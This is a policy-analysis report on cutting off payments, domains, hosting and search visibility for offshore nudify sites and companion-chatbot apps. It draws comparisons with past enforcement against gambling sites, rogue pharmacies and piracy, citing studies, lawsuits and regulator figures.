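Many other governments have tried to block gambling payments, but hardly anyone has measured the results. By 2018, about 30 per cent of European Union and European Economic Area countries blocked payments in some form, half the number that blocked gambling websites. In a paper published in 2023, reviewers found only 14 publications on payment and website blocking. Seven were case studies of single countries and three were legal analyses. None measured whether payment blocking reduced offshore gambling. The reviewers did not grade the publications' quality. They read only the first 50 results from each large database, so they may have missed some studies, but they are unlikely to have missed a substantial body of evidence.

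The case studies do suggest why results might vary. France's gambling regulator had to go to court to block websites but could block payments without doing so, yet by 2020 it had never used that power. Foreign payment services and digital wallets make payments hard to block everywhere. When a player moves money from a bank to a wallet and then to a casino, the bank sees only the payment to the wallet. To be sure of stopping gambling payments, it would have to block every customer of the wallet, most of whom may never gamble.

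Norway's regulator has gone further than most by ordering banks to block transactions with unlicensed gambling companies. Banks need to know which accounts the companies use, and privacy objections complicated the scheme from the start. In 2022 the regulator said it considered payment blocking effective. However, researchers had estimated at the start of the decade that offshore sites took most of the online market for some kinds of gambling in countries with strict state monopolies, including Norway. For Europe as a whole, the online gambling industry's own association put the offshore share of all gambling at around 17 per cent in 2021.

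These estimates do not prove the Norwegian regulator wrong. A state monopoly gives players less choice and so more reason to gamble abroad, and the offshore share might have been even higher if banks had not blocked payments. Testing this would require comparing Norwegians' offshore spending before and after the blocking began, or comparing Norway with a similar country that did not block payments. None of the 14 publications made either comparison.

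## Can payments be cut off from AI applications run from abroad?

AI applications take payments much as the pharmacies and casinos did, but the amounts are usually smaller and nothing has to be shipped. The best evidence concerns nudify tools, which researchers have studied more closely than companion apps. Any small AI seller could use the same payment routes.

### How the applications charge

Nudify sites typically give new users one to five free images before charging. They generally sell subscriptions or prepaid credits, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). An image costs 10 to 50 cents in credits, and credit bundles start at $9.99. Subscriptions cost $9.99 to $19.99 a month. A companion app like Mia could charge in the same ways, with credits for pictures and a subscription for longer conversations.

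Bundles suit card payments because a seller that pays its bank up to $2 per transaction would lose money selling 20-cent images one at a time. Bundles also keep the bank from seeing what the customer does next. The bank sees only a $10 payment, perhaps labelled "digital content". Such a label reveals little about the material behind it, according to Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026).

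The free images limit what cutting off payments can achieve. A pupil who wants one fake nude of a classmate may never reach the payment page. Closing the site's payment account would stop that pupil only if the owner stopped paying for the servers because the income was gone.

### Which payment companies appear on nudify sites

In March 2026 ISD surveyed 181 nudify sites, which together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. An automated scan for the names, logos and code of payment companies found Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. It found references to cryptocurrency on 24.

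These counts may overstate how common card payments are. A site can copy a Visa logo to seem trustworthy, and ISD did not check whether any of the accounts worked. The scan also missed some cryptocurrency payments, because some processors create a new receiving address for each sale. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what the sites were selling.

The researchers then examined 28 of the busier sites by hand and followed their payment pages. Some "pay by card" buttons led to an intermediary that took the customer's card payment and paid the site in cryptocurrency. The customer saw a familiar checkout screen, but the nudify site needed no card account of its own. At least four of the 28 accepted a large messaging app's in-house currency. One site with more than a million visitors a month also recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts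 and pass the money on. These sites could use services that already existed, whereas the poker companies had needed invented shops and a stake in a bank to disguise their payments.

Lakatos, an investigative researcher working with the publication Indicator, led a review of 85 nudify sites that found a similar pattern. Some of the sites took card payments through well-known payment and cryptocurrency companies, either directly or through a go-between. Indicator also estimated the sites' combined revenue at up to $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI 'nudify' websites are reportedly making millions*. This upper estimate is much less certain than the figures for RX-Promotion, whose accounts leaked.

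One site claims in its advertising to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who brought it customers, at up to 40 per cent of each sale. If that is true, those promoters generated at least $6.5 million in sales ($2.6 million ÷ 0.4). The site has a reason to exaggerate because it is trying to recruit promoters, but the commission rate is close to what the pharmacy programmes paid their advertisers.

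Unlike McCoy and colleagues, ISD's researchers made no test purchases, because they did not want to fund the sites. They therefore could not tell whether a few banks serve most of the trade. A card network or regulator could find out by buying credits without uploading a photograph. At $10 a purchase, buying once from each of the 181 sites would cost about $1,800 plus staff time. The purchases would have to be repeated as sites changed accounts, and some payments could be traced only as far as a cryptocurrency intermediary.

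### Civitai's loss of card payments

The best-documented case of payment pressure on an AI service involves Civitai, an American site where people share image-generating models and pay to run them. Civitai is neither offshore nor a thin wrapper, but the case is relevant because payment companies pressed it to change what its users could make. That is closer to enforcing a behavioural safeguard than closing a pharmacy is.

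According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how the site instead banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money on likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, which said it would stop serving the site on 23 May and then stopped a day early.

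On 22 May Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. The ban covered even fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said that it had to be complete that week. The company also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a newly signed American law against non-consensual intimate images. These laws may have contributed to the ban, but the payment companies set the deadline.

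The ban covered models made to reproduce real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 of them on the site, about 15 per cent of the files it surveyed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had downloaded many of these models before the ban and worked together to upload more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Anyone with a copy could also keep using it at home without paying.

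Civitai did not regain card payments in return. The number of people buying its credits fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53 per cent. Some of those who stopped buying may have stocked up in May, as Civitai urged in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). In October the company opened a separate site that took cards but allowed no adult content, while its main site kept adult content and relied on other payment methods.

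Civitai gave up likenesses of real people, which its business could survive without, but it would not give up adult content altogether. It also had reason to keep its concessions while it hoped for a new payment processor. When users asked why it did not reverse the earlier concessions, since they had failed, it replied that doing so would immediately end any chance of taking cards again. An operator that no longer hoped to take cards would not have that reason to keep its concessions.

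Payment companies pressed other sites too. In July 2025 a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in what it called a temporary measure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Users who had switched from one site to the other were affected by the same pressure on both.

### The attorneys general's letters

American officials tried to extend this pressure to nudify tools in general. On 22 August 2025, 47 State Attorneys General (2025), including three from US territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. The attorneys general noted that sellers of the tools displayed these companies' logos. They asked each company to explain how it found such sellers and cut off their payments, and to commit to doing more, in particular by looking for sellers itself instead of waiting for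 reports.

The attorneys general set no deadline and threatened no penalty. Only one of the six companies answered Payments Dive, a trade publication, in the first few days. Mastercard said that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated cases that it noticed or that others reported. That is close to the system that let brand owners complain about counterfeit drugs. But drug makers had a commercial reason to keep making test purchases, and a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude of her has no staff to make them.

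Little seems to have changed in the following months. Ten of the leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). This does not prove that payment companies did nothing, since a site can lose its card account and still attract free users. In early 2026 Visa faced a shareholder proposal to report on how its network might assist AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography. Visa answered that its existing ban on illegal activity was enough, Payment Expert reported.

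### When the app store is also the cashier

A developer who sells through Apple's or Google's app store does not need a card account for those sales, because the customer pays the store, which keeps a share and passes on the rest. The store therefore knows which app each payment is for, and its reviewers have had a chance to try the app. It can end new downloads and sales in one step by removing the app.

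When an app is sold through an app store, an enforcer can also identify who handles the payments without making a test purchase. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent letters telling Apple to remove eight nudify apps and Google to remove five, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026) reported. If the same products had been sold by card on an offshore website, the city would first have had to find out which banks were handling the money.

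But a store that takes a share of each sale also loses money when it removes an app. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) cites an estimate by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from such apps. The estimate is a poor measure of the trade in fake nudes because it includes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that people pay to use for many reasons. An earlier investigation by the same group, cited by ISD, put the revenue of the apps it found at $117 million.

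Even a store that wants to stop such sales can miss some. When a customer buys the messaging app's currency through the store and spends it on a nudify bot inside the app, the store sees only the first purchase. To block the second, it would have to press the messaging company to police its bots, or remove an app that many people use for ordinary conversation. A developer removed from the store can also move the product to a website and look for a bank, but would lose customers who would have found or paid for it more easily on their phones.

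### What a small application would lose

Suppose Mia's makers earn $20,000 a month from 2,000 subscribers who pay $10 each. If their bank holds back 10 per cent of revenue for 180 days, the method used for RX-Promotion gives:

10% × $20,000 × 6 = $12,000

With a 90-day holdback, the figure is $6,000. If the makers keep half their revenue as profit, which is a guess, four weeks without sales costs them about another $9,000. The total is between $15,000 and $21,000, or roughly a month's revenue, which would hurt two people living off the app.

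A subscription business has more to lose than this, because closing the account also stops automatic renewals. Every subscriber has to enter card details again, and some will leave instead. If half left, the makers would lose $5,000 of profit a month, and after three or four months the total would exceed the original loss. Half is probably too high. The number of buyers at Civitai fell by about that much, but Civitai had no ordinary card payments at all, whereas Mia's makers might find a new bank within weeks.

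In their first month they would have little to lose, and they could start again under another name with the same program.

Mia's makers also have a strong incentive to lie about their business. On these sales, an ordinary merchant would pay less than $400 a month in fees. A high-risk merchant could pay $6,000, or 30 per cent of revenue, mostly because of the $2 charge on each $10 payment. The makers could therefore save more than $5,600 a month by calling Mia ordinary software. If card companies classed every companion app as high-risk, they would punish honest makers most and give the others a good reason to hide what they sell.

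So the threat of a closed account should work best on a small application that has loyal subscribers and can keep them after adding a safeguard. Mia's makers would probably accept a suicide protocol to avoid losing $15,000. Complying would cost a nudify site of the same size its whole $20,000 a month, so its owner would do better to accept the loss and find another way to get paid.

### The danger of censorship

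Payment companies can make a lawful business change what it sells, sometimes quickly. After Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in 2020, the site removed millions of videos within days and tightened its checks on new ones, according to Payment Expert. Critics object that companies with this much power will also use it against content that is legal and harms nobody.

In 2025 the game shops Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. Valve, which owns Steam, blamed Mastercard. Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* explains how both accounts could be partly true. The companies that processed Steam's payments demanded the removals, citing a Mastercard rule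 against "illegal or brand-damaging transactions". Since Mastercard and the processors could each deny responsibility, game makers had no obvious place to appeal.

The phrase "brand-damaging" covers much legal content, and payment companies have not applied such rules consistently. Stripe bars a wide range of lawful sexual businesses. Yet 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that it also made money from AI platforms that people used to make sexual images of others without consent. Civitai's processors demanded the removal of all adult content, although the clearest harm came from AI models that depict real people. Protecting its brand gives a company little reason to distinguish between consensual and non-consensual sexual content.

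The American government has since discouraged payment companies from cutting off some customers. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission warned Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Visa that denying people services because of their politics or religion could lead to enforcement action (Hill, 2026, *FTC Warns Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe, Visa About Debanking*). The warning gives payment companies another reason to hesitate before dropping a seller whose business is legal, although it was not about adult content.

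The objection is weak for nudify tools in countries that ban them. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to supply one. A payment company that drops such a seller does not have to judge what is tasteful, and Mastercard's promise to allow lawful purchases does not cover these sales.

Companion apps are harder to cut off from payments, because the product is usually legal and a bank cannot see how it treats its users. If the bank acted only after a regulator found a specific breach, Mia's makers would know what to fix and whom to challenge.

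## What do domain seizures and website blocking achieve?

A nudify site that loses its card account can still provide free images, and a companion app can keep running for people who have already paid. To stop either one, an enforcer has to act against the website itself, by getting its web address disabled, having internet providers block it, or persuading its hosting company to drop it. Each is much faster than suing a foreign operator, but many operators can be back online soon afterwards.

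### Names, connections and machines

An American company runs the registry, or master list, of .com names, so a judge in the United States can order it to redirect Mia's address even if her makers have never been there. Visitors then see a police notice instead of the site, as happened at two deepfake sites in June 2026, according to TechSpot. A registrar can also disable a name after a complaint, without a court order. Either way, the name no longer leads to the site from anywhere. Mia's makers can buy another name in minutes, perhaps with an ending managed from a less cooperative country, but they then have to tell their users the new address.

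A block by internet providers leaves the site online and affects only those providers' customers, who get an error or a warning page when they type the address. ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, uses section 313 of the Telecommunications Act to ask providers to block sites (Winston, 2026, *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites*). In Britain, Ofcom has to go to court. The site's operator can get round a block by using a new address until the regulator adds it to the list. Users can also get round it with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country by routing their traffic through it. For that reason, ACMA (2025) considers having a domain name removed more effective than having it blocked. Removal also saves the regulator the time and cost of a blocking request.

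An enforcer can also try to get an application's servers cut off. Besides a hosting company, many sites use a delivery network such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic between the server and visitors, stores copies of pages near those visitors and absorbs attacks meant to overload the site. These companies can close an account under their own terms, and a court with jurisdiction over them can order them to. A thin wrapper has little to move, so a developer with a recent backup could probably have it running on another host the same day. Without a backup, data may be lost permanently. Mia's makers could rewrite her instructions from memory, but they could not recreate two years of each user's conversations.

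### The pharmacies' spare doors

Interpol coordinates Operation Pangea, an annual week in which police carry out raids and close pharmacy websites in bulk. In 2014, 111 countries took part. Leontiadis and Hutchings (2015), in *Scripting the crime commission process in the illicit online prescription drug trade*, concluded that the effects of such operations were short-lived and that closing a site often failed because the pharmacy could move to another server.

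Many of those servers hosted ordinary websites, including a university news centre's, that advertisers for the pharmacies had broken into. The advertisers made the sites redirect people who had searched for drugs. Leontiadis and colleagues had earlier tracked 218 drug-related searches every day for nine months, and found more than 7,000 hacked servers leading to a few hundred pharmacies. Because so many servers led to each pharmacy, shutting one down made little difference.

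The pharmacies could replace their own domain names almost as easily. RX-Promotion spent only about 1.5 per cent of its sales on domain names, so it could treat seized names as a running cost. Complaints to registrars also depended on somebody noticing the site first. Leontiadis and Hutchings cite eupillz.com, which sold prescription drugs in 2013 but appeared on none of the main lists of approved or rogue pharmacies. They argue that enforcers should target the few services the trade could not do without, and keep doing so for longer than a week.

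### Gambling sites in Kentucky and Australia

In September 2008 a Kentucky judge approved the seizure of 141 gambling domain names. The state argued that a domain name was a gambling device, like a slot machine, which its law allowed it to confiscate. In October the judge offered to spare any site that blocked visitors from Kentucky. An appeals court halted the seizure in January 2009 because it did not consider a domain name a gambling device. In March 2010 the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision because the trade groups opposing the seizure had not shown that they represented any of the owners. After eighteen months it was still unclear whether the state could take the names. If it had, players in countries where the sites were legal would also have lost access to the sites through those names.

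Australia blocks illegal offshore gambling sites only for its own residents. The communications regulator, ACMA, gained stronger powers over offshore gambling in 2017 and made its first blocking request in November 2019. By May 2022, internet providers had blocked 481 sites and more than 160 services had left the Australian market, according to ACMA (2022). By mid-2026, more than 1,700 sites had been blocked and more than 230 operators had left, according to Focus Gaming News' *Australia blocks six more illegal gambling sites*.

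The departures are the programme's best result, but most came early. The first 160 or so coincided with about three blocks per departure, and the next 70 with about seventeen. Some companies must have left before any blocking began, because ACMA has counted departures since 2017. The most likely explanation is that companies with a reputation or a licence to protect left once Australia began to enforce its law, while those that remained were more willing to buy new web addresses.

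Around the 2023 Women's World Cup, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) reviewed 200 offshore gambling services and found 18 in breach. Three withdrew when ACMA told them they were in breach, and internet providers had to block the other 15, according to ACMA's *FIFA Women’s World Cup gambling crackdown results released* (2024).

Many of the sites blocked since then are copies of one another. Providers blocked 71 addresses from July to September 2025, according to ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling* (2025). ACMA reported that they blocked 109 in the first quarter of 2026 and 187 in the second. The second-quarter list, in ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026), includes 12 addresses for the casino WinSpirit and 22 for Wonaco, most of which are Wonaco's name followed by a number. The number of blocked sites is therefore a better measure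 of how many addresses casinos are buying than of how many casinos have closed.

Blocks keep people away from the addresses they cover. iGaming Capital's *Australian regulator issues blocking orders against affiliates masquerading as reviewers* reported a 95 per cent fall in traffic to the top ten gambling sites blocked by June 2021. That figure doesn't measure how much offshore gambling by Australians fell, because it leaves out anyone who followed a blocked site to a new address or switched to another site.

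More recently, ACMA has approached the casinos' suppliers. It says registrars and hosts acted on its reports in most cases, but gives no figures. It also wrote to 63 software companies whose games appeared on the site of one persistent offender. Online casinos rent many of their games, much as Mia's makers might rent a model. The supplier can remove a game or block it for players in Australia, and the casino can't undo that by changing its web address. Twenty-seven of the companies promised to comply and acted at once, and seven more removed their games or blocked Australian players.

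### Blocking one site or many

The clearest test of blocking comes from film and television piracy in Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. A 2020 study by Brett Danaher and colleagues compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them less or not at all. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users turned to other pirate sites and VPNs, and did not use legal services more. After providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, the blocked sites' users made more use of legal services. The 2014 blocks increased their use of paid subscription sites by 7 to 12 per cent.

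People can easily replace one blocked site, but when dozens are blocked at once, some decide that looking for others is not worth the trouble. They also need an acceptable alternative. For example, a film pirate could subscribe to Netflix and watch much the same things.

People do not always switch to a legal alternative. ICLE's *Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, a white paper from an American think tank, cites a survey of 5,100 sports bettors in states where betting is legal. About a third admitted to using at least one offshore site. ICLE blames this partly on taxes, which raise licensed bookmakers' prices, and on offshore sites' bigger bonuses.

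Users of an unsafe companion app could move to a safer one, although those who want something the safer app refuses to provide may keep looking. Somebody who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful product to move to. Blocking nudify sites can at most discourage such people, and only if it covers most of the sites they could easily find.

### Who keeps nudify sites online

Two companies served almost three-quarters of the 181 nudify sites ISD studied, which makes the trade look easy to disrupt at first. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites and Vercel, a hosting company popular with web developers, served another 28. Domain registrations were less concentrated, with 65 at Namecheap and about 12 per cent each at GoDaddy and Cloudflare's own registrar. ISD found no sign that any of these companies knew of their role.

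If Cloudflare and Namecheap both acted, they could disrupt much of the trade within days. But operators could switch to other delivery networks and registrars that sell much the same service. ISD warns that the standard web software behind most of the sites lets operators move quickly, so suppliers would have to act together and repeatedly, because a single week of coordinated action could end much as Operation Pangea did.

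More promisingly, there are fewer operators than sites. Owners had hidden their names in the public registration records of 144 of the 181 domains, so ISD compared the sites' favicons, the small icons that browsers show on a tab, and looked for shared servers and contact addresses. In a closer study of 28 busy sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains with matching icons. Nine domains shared both a server address and an icon. Matching icons can come from a shared template, but matching support addresses and payment pages are stronger evidence of a shared operator.

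Operators run several sites partly to reach different audiences and partly, it seems, to stay in business if one is shut down. If a registrar disables one domain, the others are already running and may already rank in search results. An enforcer that closes one site without identifying the owner's other sites may only move customers to another of them. Identifying the sites takes more work, but it can allow the enforcer to file one complaint instead of a dozen.

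Even when investigators find a group's owner, a court may be unable to act against it. One of the busiest nudify sites had company registrations in Belize and at a residential address in Norwich, England, while its terms of service were governed by Estonian law. One company collected the customers' money and another provided the service. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, with registrations as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered in only one country with transparent rules on ownership. An investigator might therefore need help from three governments to identify a single website's owner.

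### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 heavily visited nudify sites based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, as Fortune (2024) reported. Some defendants were still anonymous. The city had identified more of them by March 2025, when it amended its complaint and added other sites.

By June 2025, ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, partly because some registrars and registries had agreed to help, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. The announcement does not give separate counts for sites that closed and sites that only blocked visitors from California, which would have stayed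 open to everyone else.

Progress then slowed. In February 2026 Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 sites were closed, "at least in California". The city had served papers on eight defendants, settled with two, and was still trying to serve one. It expected to win by default against at least three others, including Itai Tech, which had paid Ofcom's fine only months earlier. A default judgment gives the city a court order to show registrars and hosts, but it does not make a foreign company pay.

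The lawsuit did not visibly shrink the trade. Visits to the leading nudify sites were still rising slightly in October 2025, after most of the closures. The trade might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but users of the 11 closed sites had plenty of others to choose from.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in early May 2025. In a notice on its home page, the site said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss had made it impossible to continue, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The owner promised not to relaunch. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* pointed out that nobody outside the site knew which company had withdrawn or why. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier,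 so the provider may have been reacting to the coming law.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks what happened next on three other sites. It compares each site's deepfake section with a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections, chosen to match the deepfake section's trend before the closure. A later gap between the two probably reflects a change specific to deepfakes. The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the closure.

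| Section | Change in posts per week | Change in newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 (not significant) | no reliable estimate |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 (not significant) | no reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | users are anonymous |

The 4chan board is the most relevant to AI tools, because its users ask one another to make images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86 per cent were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. The statistical evidence is weaker for this board, since such a rise would stand out from its nine comparison sections by chance about one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days in April.

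People moving from MrDeepFakes cannot account for all of this growth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted 48,734 posts there over its seven years, or about 130 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times that, and its rise began in mid-March, before the closure. MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than on average, but better AI tools and publicity about the new law must also have brought in new people. The study cannot separate the effects of the closure from those of the law, and it did not count people who watched without posting. It shows that losing the best-known site did not reduce activity on the others.

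Even so, the closure left the site without its archive or its meeting place, and its owner gave up. Most blocks do not achieve this. The owner's lack of a usable backup probably mattered as much as the provider's decision. A nudify tool would be easier to restart, because it has no archive to lose and its owner can install the same model on another server.

### Seizures in 2026

In June 2026, U.S. federal agents seized the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of well-known women. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, described this as the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). Italian police had reported the site to the Americans, who passed evidence to France under an international cybercrime treaty. French police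 arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency. The arrest gave this seizure a better chance of lasting than most, because it made it harder for the owner to register a new name.

New York targeted more sites but made no arrests. On 14 September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized 12 domains under a court order. The sites sold finished fake sexual videos of about 1,200 people, mostly women in public life, rather than tools for making such videos. According to Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, the case began with a complaint from a woman who had found images of herself.

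District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running and told reporters that the companies hosting such material were a good place to start. The state law behind the seizure makes the offence a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in jail, which gives foreign police little reason to look for the owners. Bragg's office promised to watch for the same sites under new names. There seems to be no public account of whether any have appeared.

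### Britain's court orders

The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court for business disruption measures. A service restriction order requires payment companies, advertising services or search engines to stop dealing with a site. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block British users' access to it. Ofcom can seek an access order only if cutting off services would not be enough to prevent significant harm. In urgent cases, the court can make an interim order before Ofcom has finished its investigation.

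No court appears to have granted such an order yet. The Ofcom cases described earlier ended in fines, age checks or geoblocks. If an operator voluntarily withdraws from Britain, Ofcom has no case to take to court, and the threat of an order may have encouraged some to withdraw. Until Ofcom obtains an order, nobody knows how long a court would take or how the order would deal with copies of a site under new names.

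Ofcom would have many sites to target. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 nudify sites in ISD's survey were open to visitors from Britain. Only two of those checked that users were adults, another 61 asked visitors to click a button to say they were over 18, and the remaining 100 did neither. Taking these sites to court one at a time would be slow, so orders that covered all of an owner's sites would be much more useful.

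### What blocking costs other people

A badly targeted block can cut off access to innocent sites. In 2013 Australia's companies regulator used section 313 to have providers block a fraud site's IP address. More than a thousand other sites shared that address, including the Melbourne Free University's, and were blocked too. Nudify sites behind Cloudflare also share addresses with ordinary businesses. Blocking by domain name, as ACMA does for gambling sites, avoids this problem. It can still block too much, though, if a nudify tool is part of a general image-editing site with thousands of legitimate users.

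Seizures and blocking also put lawful speech at risk. Legal experts warned that San Francisco's lawsuit could lead to free-speech challenges under the US First Amendment, according to Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). The objection has limited force against a site that makes fake nudes of real people without their consent, but it is much stronger for a companion app, whose main product is conversation, most of it lawful.

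Blocking a companion app could harm the users it is meant to protect. Somebody who confides in Mia about suicidal thoughts may try to open the site and get an error. A warning page is better, because it can explain what has happened and give a helpline number. After a domain seizure, the enforcer controls the page that visitors see and could put the same information there.

VPNs weaken blocks but do not make them useless. The fall in traffic to Australia's blocked casinos suggests that many people will not install a VPN for a site they use occasionally. Those who do are the keenest users, perhaps including the lonely teenager who talks to Mia for hours every night. A VPN can also defeat safeguards that depend on location. If Mia's makers check ages only for British visitors, a child in Britain who uses a VPN to appear to be in another country will not see the check.

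### Whether a blocked application comes back safer

None of the nudify or deepfake sites in these cases is known to have returned with safeguards. Their owners closed, geoblocked or moved them, and Briver's settlement bans it from running such sites at all.

The closest examples of seized web addresses being returned on conditions come from gambling. PokerStars and Full Tilt got theirs back after agreeing to refuse American players, and the Kentucky judge offered similar terms. In both cases the operator had to turn away customers from one place, which an official can check by visiting the site from there. If a court returned Mia's address on condition that the chatbot respond properly to suicidal users, somebody would have to keep testing its conversations.

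Threatening a block, with a deadline and a clear list of required changes, is also more likely to produce safeguards than imposing one. The pornography sites that added age checks for Ofcom were still online and earning money from British visitors. Once Mia's makers have lost their address, bought another and told their subscribers about it, they would gain little from getting the old one back. The threat has to cover the next address as well, or Mia's makers can buy it before the deadline.

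## Do search and advertising bans keep customers away?

An operator that has replaced a lost web address still has to get customers to visit the new one. People usually find a site through a search engine, an advertisement or a link someone has posted. A few large companies run most of the search engines and advertising networks, and they can drop an advertiser without a court order. The best evidence of the effect comes from online pharmacies.

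### Google's ban on pharmacy advertisements

A search engine ranks its unpaid results by estimated relevance and sells places above or beside them to advertisers, who pay for each click. In February 2010 Google announced that it would sell those places to pharmacies seeking American customers only if the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) had certified them. Microsoft and Yahoo followed in June. Press coverage increased in August 2011, when Google forfeited $500 million over its earlier pharmacy advertisements. The ban did not apply to unpaid results, so customers could still find uncertified pharmacies with a little more searching.

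To see how many did, *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014) used figures from comScore, which tracks the browsing of about a million American households and scales up the results to the whole country. The study covered 528 search terms on five search engines from September 2008 to September 2012. Of the banned sites, 25 held a certificate from another body, such as a Canadian trade association, and 135 had none. Google had officially refused advertisements from uncertified sites even before 2010, but its screening had missed many of them. The table gives the average number of clicks per site per month.

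| Banned sites | Clicks | Before the ban | After the ban | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by another body | Paid | 6,531 | 639 | 2 |
| | Unpaid | 1,823 | 5,642 | 4,824 |
| | Total | 8,354 | 6,281 | 4,826 |
| Uncertified | Paid | 697 | 52 | 22 |
| | Unpaid | 670 | 880 | 497 |
| | Total | 1,367 | 932 | 519 |

After the ban, the average site with another certificate lost 5,892 paid clicks a month but gained 3,819 unpaid ones, which made up for about 65 per cent of the loss. Its total clicks fell by 25 per cent, and by 42 per cent once the settlement had made the news. Uncertified sites at first replaced only a third of their lost paid clicks with unpaid ones. By the last period, they had fewer unpaid clicks than before the ban, and their total had fallen by 62 per cent.

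Some of this might have happened without a ban, so the researchers compared each pharmacy with a weighted mix of other health sites whose unpaid clicks had followed the same trend before 2010. By this comparison, the median site with another certificate gained unpaid clicks equal to 44 per cent of all its earlier traffic following the ban, and 36 per cent following the settlement. Uncertified sites had no statistically reliable gain.

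Uncertified sites may have ranked too low for customers to find them, or customers may have become warier. Chesnes and colleagues think wariness played a part, because the two groups still differed among sites that had received similar numbers of unpaid clicks before the ban. Monthly searches for LegitScript, a company that checks pharmacies, also rose from 18 to 1,275, but Google had by then hired it to apply the ban, which must have made it better known. If customers did become warier, some of the fall came from the publicity, and a ban that nobody heard about would have a smaller effect.

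The recovery was strongest after searches for discount pharmacies, so people who wanted cheap drugs seem to have found pharmacies without the help of advertisements. Many of them may have come to little harm. In an earlier set of test purchases, every sample from sites with a certificate other than the NABP's was genuine, and the drugs cost about half as much as at NABP-certified sites. Yet by the last period, the sites with other certificates accounted for more than 40 per cent of the clicks that banned pharmacies had lost. The figures leave out customers who typed an address or used a bookmark, and they do not show who bought anything.

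### How illegal sellers climb the unpaid results

A pharmacy that cannot buy search ads can try to cheat its way into the unpaid results. *Pick Your Poison*, by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, describes how attackers did this with hacked websites that redirected customers to pharmacies, a method called search poisoning. When a search engine's indexing program visits a hacked site, the site returns a page full of drug names and links to other hacked sites, which raises its position in searches for drugs. The site redirects only people who arrive from one of those searches and shows everyone else the usual page, so its owner may not notice for a long time.

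Search engines began to hide users' search terms from the sites they visited, so attackers could no longer tell which visitors to a hacked site wanted drugs. Some responded by making hacked sites show a small pharmacy shopfront to everyone who came from a search engine.

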